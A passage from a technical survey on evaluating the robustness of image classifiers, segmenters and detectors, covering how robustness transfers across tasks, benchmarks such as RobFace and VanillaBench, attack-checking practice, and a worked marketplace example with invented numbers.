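| Detection, fine-tuned | – | 72% | 89% |

MoCoV3's advantage carries over to other classification datasets but almost disappears in segmentation and detection. In detection, SwAV and the supervised backbone differ by 17 points after fine-tuning but by only three with a frozen backbone, so most of the 17-point gap cannot come from the pretrained features alone.

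Çağatan and colleagues also compared how the eight backbones ranked on ImageNet and on other classification datasets. Under attacks computed separately for each image, the drop on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the drop on the other datasets after linear probing, but only 0.12 after full fine-tuning. Under universal perturbations, where one pattern must fool the network on many images, the correlation remained high after fine-tuning, at 0.88.

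With only eight networks, these correlations are imprecise. A measured value of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and 0.79 with anything from about 0.2 to nearly 1. The attacks also seem fairly weak, since the supervised ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over all attacks, whereas AutoAttack can reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero. None of the backbones was trained to resist attacks, so the study can't show whether strong adversarial robustness would survive the same change of task.

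### Larger comparisons

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors in 6,139 evaluations. For each model, it reports the lowest score under any of several attacks and the lowest under any corruption. Each corruption is scored over a whole test set, so choosing the worst corruption for each image would give a lower score.

In segmentation, ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 made almost all the models fail completely, so they could not be compared. Under ℓ2 attacks, models that resisted attacks better also tended to resist corruptions better, though the paper calls this relationship "not strong" in its analysis and strong in its summary. It found no such relationship in detection. However, a few realistic corruptions, such as simulated camera movement, made the detectors fail almost completely, so their lowest corruption scores were all close to zero. A relationship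 could exist at milder settings.

Transformer backbones resisted corruptions better in both tasks, in line with Yamada and Otani's results. The paper also reports a strong correlation between segmentation scores on synthetic and real corruptions. That is more encouraging than Taori and colleagues' result, but such a correlation can arise simply because better models do better on both. *OOD-CV* (2021) uses real photographs instead of simulated changes for classification, detection and pose estimation, with separate labels for changes in shape, texture, context and weather.

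*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested models for satellite and aerial images under 12 corruptions, such as cloud, haze and motion blur. The paper concluded that a larger backbone helps in scene classification but makes segmentation and detection more sensitive to corruption. The table averages its results for two models, RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP, each with a smaller backbone (ViT-B) and a larger one (ViT-L).

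| Task and backbone | Clean score | Corrupted score | Drop in points | Drop as share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, smaller | 96.9 | 88.8 | 8.1 | 8.3% |
| Classification, larger | 96.4 | 91.1 | 5.4 | 5.6% |
| Segmentation, smaller | 50.9 | 45.7 | 5.2 | 10.1% |
| Segmentation, larger | 56.8 | 49.7 | 7.1 | 12.5% |
| Detection, smaller | 60.3 | 54.8 | 5.5 | 9.1% |
| Detection, larger | 70.0 | 63.7 | 6.3 | 9.0% |

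The larger backbone scores higher on corrupted images in every task, so a user would still prefer it. In detection, it loses more points only because its clean score is higher, and the relative drops are nearly equal. Segmentation is the only task where the larger backbone seems more sensitive in both absolute and relative terms.

*REOBench* also reports a large change in model ranking between tasks. Under corruption, ScaleMAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, has the highest segmentation score (60.0) and the lowest classification score (50.3%) of all the models tested. Much of this difference is already present on clean images, where ScaleMAE is also strong at segmentation and weak at classification.

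A single training method can nevertheless help with several tasks. *Suppress and Diversify* compares how a network's earliest filters respond to clean and corrupted images during the first few rounds of training. It keeps the half whose responses change least and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of the filters it kept. On corrupted segmentation sets, mIoU rose by 1.4 to 6.3 points, usually with a small loss on clean images. Detectors gained 0.5 to 2.2 points of mAP under corruption.

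On real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, one of six segmentation networks gained 3.8 points, another gained 1.6 and the other four changed by 0.3 points or less. The method works during training, so these gains may come from applying it separately to each task. They don't show that a classifier stays robust when a developer reuses it.

### Why robustness may not survive a change of task

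The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites robust features. Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes performance on the new task's clean images, so it can replace a feature that is stable under noise with one that fits those images better. Yamada and Otani tested this by varying the learning rate. A lower rate changes the weights less, and the network lost a smaller share of its score under corruption. But its clean scores were also lower, as were its corrupted scores in detection, so part of the apparent benefit came from the lower clean score.

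Fine-tuning can make a network less vulnerable. In Çağatan and colleagues' tests on other classification datasets, it reduced the average drop in accuracy under image-specific attacks from 60% to 49%. It also changed how the networks ranked. On CIFAR-10, under a one-step attack, SwAV had the largest drop after linear probing (79%) and the smallest after fine-tuning (17%), while the supervised network went from the smallest (53%) to the largest (35%). A one-step attack can badly overestimate robustness, so the ranking might not reverse under a stronger attack.

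If fine-tuning removes robustness, one remedy is to train for robustness again during fine-tuning. Yamada and Otani tried this with the augmentation method PRIME, on a backbone already pretrained with it. The segmentation score under corruption rose from 28.6 to 30.6, with no loss on clean images. In detection, the clean score fell from 36.4 to 31.5 and the corrupted score from 28.3 to 24.8. The relative drop between them still shrank slightly, from 22.3% to 21.2%, so using that measure alone would make the worse detector look more robust.

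A second possible cause is the head, which has its own weights and may amplify small changes in the backbone's features. Çağatan and colleagues looked for this in classifiers by measuring how far an attack turned the vector of output scores relative to the vector of features. After linear probing, networks with a higher ratio tended to lose more accuracy, and the ratio explained 56–85% of the variation in that loss between networks. After fine-tuning, it explained only 5–52%. This correlation covers eight networks under a one-step attack, so it is only weak evidence that the head causes the errors.

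For segmentation, Çağatan and colleagues infer that attacks mainly exploit the task-specific layers, because scores fell by a similar proportion with every backbone. But an attack strong enough to defeat every system would also produce similar drops, wherever the weakness was. A direct test would be to attack systems that share the same backbone but have different task-specific layers.

Attack goals also differ between tasks. An attack on a classifier needs to change only one label. In segmentation, changing a single pixel's label hardly affects the score, so the attack has to cause errors across much of the image. An attack on a detector can make it miss an object, report one that isn't there, misplace a bounding box or assign the wrong label. A detector that resists one of these attacks may not resist the others.

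*SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses two attacks designed for segmentation but only general-purpose attacks for detection, because specialised ones do not fit every type of detector. The paper acknowledges that this may miss weaknesses specific to detection. None of these studies varied the attacker's goal while keeping the network and perturbation set the same, so they do not show how much the goal contributes to the differences between tasks.

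## Combining fixed test sets and search in one evaluation

A developer usually needs results from both a fixed test set and a search. The fixed test set gives a repeatable average that laboratories can compare years apart. The search finds each model's own errors and puts an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, but its scores are harder to compare between models.

### When a lower score may mean a harder test

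Suppose a search leaves model A with 60% accuracy and model B with 70%. Zhang and colleagues, who use an image generator in their search, point out that A may have scored lower only because it received harder images.

With a fixed perturbation set and a perfect search, this would not matter. Both models would start from the same photographs and face the same allowed changes, and each score would be the model's true worst-case accuracy. In practice, the comparison can go wrong in three ways:

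- The search may work better on one model, for example because the other hides its gradient.
- The allowed changes may differ. When a vote of other models decides where each search stops, some images move further than others.
- The starting photographs may differ. The framework of Sarkar and colleagues skips any photograph that the attacked network already misclassifies, so a weak network leaves an easier collection.

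Evaluators can give every search the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network. This is fair for comparing attacks, but the same amount of computation may find a larger share of one model's errors than another's. For example, two models might both have 50% robust accuracy after 100 steps, but 49% and 35% after 1,000. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend doubling the number of steps until the attack stops finding more errors. They think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they mention cases that needed a million. Croce and colleagues add that researchers should try a new attack on several models, because it may otherwise overfit to one or two defences.

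Another answer is to normalise the scores. Dividing by clean accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues do, adjusts for each model's starting accuracy but not for how hard its images became. A tester could instead divide by people's accuracy on the same images. If people get 80% of A's images right and 95% of B's, A's 60% becomes 75% of the human score and B's 70% becomes 74%, so B's ten-point lead disappears. This works only if images that are hard for people are also hard for models in general.

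Testers can also pool every model's failures into one shared test set. Suppose a search finds 100 images that model A misclassifies, 100 for model B and 20 for a more robust model C. If A correctly classifies 80 of B's images and five of C's, it scores 85 out of 220, or 39%. If testers then add 100 failures from model D, a near-copy of A, and A classifies ten of them correctly, A's score drops to 30% even though A has not changed.

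Sarkar and colleagues avoided part of this problem on CIFAR-10. They made images to fool three networks, then tested ten other robust networks on them. They also compared the results with those on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, using the same photographs for both. But a shared set of images can still miss a new model's own worst errors, as Zhang and colleagues found when they reused images on a different kind of network.

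For a fixed perturbation set, combining pooling with separate searches seems best. Every image in the pool is an allowed alteration of its original photograph, so a tester can try it on every model and count any error it causes. This can only tighten each model's upper bound, and it helps most where the separate search on a model worked badly. For generated images with no fixed limit, a shared set with human labels is easier to defend than a comparison of separate searches.

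### RobFace: turning a search into a fixed set

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, turned search results into a reusable test suite called RobFace. A face recognition system decides whether two photographs show the same person. It converts each face into a list of numbers and answers "yes" if the two lists are similar enough. RobFace covers eight kinds of change: ℓ2 and ℓ∞ pixel changes, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For glasses, Zhang and Sun built the set as follows:

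1. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs and added synthetic glasses covering at most 5% of the picture.
2. They adjusted the glasses for 100 steps, following the gradient of one recognition system. They saved each version that came closer to an error than all earlier ones, which gave about 600,000 candidates.
3. They measured the robust accuracy of five systems with PGD.
4. A genetic algorithm chose 2,334 candidates on which the five systems' scores correlated closely with their PGD results. It also favoured difficult images and large differences between systems.

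A developer then runs a new system once on the saved images, without gradients or further search. This takes about 40 seconds per kind of change, compared with 96 minutes for PGD, according to the times Zhang and Sun list. That is 0.7% of the time, although they state 0.3%. Building each set takes nearly ten hours, plus PGD runs on the five systems, so the set saves time overall only after about eleven new systems.

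Across the eight kinds of change, RobFace's scores correlated with PGD's at 0.90 to 0.99, but these figures include the five systems used to choose the images. On held-out systems the average correlation was 0.95. Zhang and Sun list nine systems in all but describe only three held-out ones. With three systems, two unrelated sets of scores would reach a correlation of 0.95 about one time in ten. High correlations on eight kinds of change are better evidence than a high correlation on one, but all eight come from the same small group of systems.

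Both the search and the selection rules mattered. When Zhang and Sun replaced the glasses found by search with random ones, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.19. When they chose images only for their correlation with PGD, the correlation was perfect on the five systems used for tuning but −0.83 on the others.

Even a perfect correlation would not make a RobFace score an estimate of worst-case accuracy. Under lighting changes, the suite ranked the systems correctly, but its scores visibly differed from PGD's. The selected images are not a random sample of faces, so the score doesn't estimate the share of faces a system would still recognize under attack. PGD is also an imperfect reference. RobFace is better suited to quickly ranking similar systems, with a direct attack on the few that matter.

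The suite can also become outdated quickly if developers train on it. Zhang and Sun fine-tuned one system on the public images, and its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. On a new set, chosen with a different random seed, it scored 0.52. They attribute the remaining gain to real improvement, since training on altered images is a form of adversarial training. That is plausible, but the second set may contain images very similar to the training images, because a new seed only changes which candidates the algorithm selects. A new PGD attack on the fine-tuned system would be a better test.

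A frozen set can become outdated even without such training, because new systems may have different weaknesses and researchers may find stronger attacks. Zhang and Sun criticise CIFAR-10-C for not adapting to new attacks, and the same criticism applies to RobFace until someone repeats the search. Keeping the seed secret protects against memorisation, but it doesn't keep the set up to date.

### One score for five kinds of image

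*A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) combines fixed test sets and search in a single score. The benchmark uses clean images, corrupted images, images attacked with AutoAttack, and two kinds of images that a classifier should reject: objects from classes it was not trained on, and unrecognisable images such as scrambled pixels.

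The classifier rejects an image if its highest label probability is below a threshold. Spratling sets the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean images it labels correctly, then uses it for every kind of image. The detection accuracy rate (DAR) counts it as a success when the classifier accepts an image and labels it correctly, or rejects an image it would have got wrong. Rejecting an image from an unknown class is always a success. The final score is the mean DAR over the five kinds of image, so adding more datasets of one kind does not give that kind more weight.

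The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. PixMix is an augmentation method that blends training images with intricate patterns.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown class | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.20% | 80.92% | 3.57% | 74.61% | 62.62% | 62.98% |
| Adversarial | 85.50% | 80.26% | 68.55% | 49.76% | 13.31% | 59.48% |
| PixMix | 92.91% | 85.36% | 5.59% | 87.98% | 99.73% | 74.31% |

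PixMix has the best mean by a wide margin but almost no resistance to attack. Its lead depends on the equal weights. If the unrecognisable images were left out, adversarial training would lead by 71.0% to 68.0%. The right weights depend on how the classifier will be used. Rejecting scrambled pixels does little for a content filter but might help a classifier attached to a faulty camera a lot.

The single score also combines an average over a known list of corrupted images with a result on attacked images that depends on how good the search was. AutoAttack searches for images that the classifier mislabels, but it does not try to get them past the rejection threshold. One network in Spratling's tests classified none of the attacked images correctly but had a DAR of 14.77% on them because it rejected some of its errors. An attack that also raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong label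 would probably lower that figure.

For choosing a classifier, the separate results are more useful than the mean. In a later version of the paper, Spratling tested leading RobustBench models and found that the top CIFAR-100 network for ℓ∞ attacks handled only 5.94% of unrecognisable images correctly. RobustBench's main leaderboards do not test for this. Spratling recommends using the mean to find promising methods and the separate results to find their remaining weaknesses.

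### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

A robust model's clean accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what the same network achieves after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel matched 184 of 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with an ordinarily trained counterpart. For 94 of these matches, the counterpart has a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose on average.

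| Leaderboard | Robust models | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ = 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 30 |

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high. Bunzel reports that the leaderboard's top model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, loses 20.21 points relative to its ordinary counterpart. This implies that the counterpart scores 95.34%, which is the accuracy *VanillaBench* lists for it on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar ordinary network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss about 5.6 points.

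Comparing networks with related but different architectures can also hide a loss of accuracy. One robust CIFAR-10 network appears 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the counterpart is smaller. The ImageNet pairs match exactly in architecture, but they use older training recipes, so the loss would be larger compared with a well-trained ordinary network today.

The averages also include models from as early as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. A developer choosing among current models should therefore look up the loss for each candidate. Bunzel keeps clean and robust accuracy separate, arguing that any single number combining them hides information.

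### An evaluation from start to finish

In this example, an online marketplace uses a classifier to sort sellers' photographs into ten categories, one of them for banned goods. Some sellers will try to fool it, and many honest sellers have poor cameras. The marketplace is considering an adversarially trained network and has 2,000 labelled photographs held out from training. All the numbers are invented.

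The testers first write down which changes they will allow, what an attacker knows and who decides the correct label. If they chose the perturbation size after seeing the results, they could pick one that makes the model look robust. They then run the tests in the order shown, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

| Test | Invented result | What the marketplace can conclude |
|---|---|---|
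| Unmodified photographs | 92%; same architecture with ordinary training, 95% | Robust training costs about 3 points on photographs from this source |
| 15 standard corruptions | 78%; ordinary network, 70% | The robust network is better on average under these corruptions |
| Four corruptions kept back until now | 68%; ordinary network, 66% | Most of that advantage does not extend to these unfamiliar types |
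| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ = 4/255 | 56%; ordinary network, 0% | Worst-case accuracy on these photographs is at most 56% |
| The same, plus an adaptive attack and other models' failures | 52% | The upper bound falls to 52% |
| Certificates for the same limit | 15% | Worst-case accuracy is between 15% and 52% |
| Grid of rotations and shifts | 65% | At most 65% of photographs survive every allowed rotation and shift |
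| Photographs that survive both the pixel and grid searches | 45% | At most 45% are safe from both kinds of change; combinations could do more harm |
| Search through an image generator, from 500 photographs | 240 apparent errors; people confirm 70 of 100 sampled | About 168 errors are genuine, give or take 17; the search may have missed others |
| 200 new photographs of goods on patterned carpets | 30% errors | The error rate for such photographs is roughly 24–36% |

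Many of the generated errors that the search found showed patterned carpets, so the last test measures this problem with a fixed set of new photographs. The testers choose the photographs without looking at the classifier's answers. These photographs can also become part of the fixed set for the next version, as long as nobody trains on them.

Before trusting the 56%, the testers should check that the attack works. Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist of mistakes that have invalidated earlier evaluations. Several of its checks take little effort:

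- An attack with many steps should find more errors than a one-step attack.
- A larger ε should never lead to fewer errors. At ℓ∞ = 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, so accuracy well above chance means that the attack is broken.
- Doubling the number of steps should make little difference.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks and random search on nearly every image. For random search, the checklist suggests at least 10,000 tries per image.

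Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. They call its items neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences at the time, did not meet all of them. A defence that passes every check still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how to design one, starting by reading the defence's description for reasons it might fail. Defeating a defence's original evaluation means that the claim of robustness needs better evidence but, as the paper points out, doesn't prove the technique worthless.

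The testers should publish the norm, ε, the number of steps and restarts, and every other attack setting, along with the code and the exact model they tested. They should also release the result for each photograph, because readers can't work out how many photographs fail overall from each attack's total alone. Suppose AutoAttack breaks 880 photographs, the adaptive attack breaks 900, and both break 820 of the same ones. Then 960 photographs fail in total, which gives the 52% in the table. When the testers compare their model with earlier ones, they should use the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each, even if the original paper reported a higher one.

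The marketplace can then use the bounds to choose a network. Suppose attackers use only pixel changes within the limit and always fool the ordinary network. If the robust network's worst-case accuracy is 52%, it makes fewer errors overall once attackers supply more than about 5.5% of the photographs. If its worst-case accuracy is 15%, they must supply more than about 17%. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice below 5.5%, and the robust one is better above 17%. Between those figures, the marketplace needs a stronger attack or more certificates to decide.
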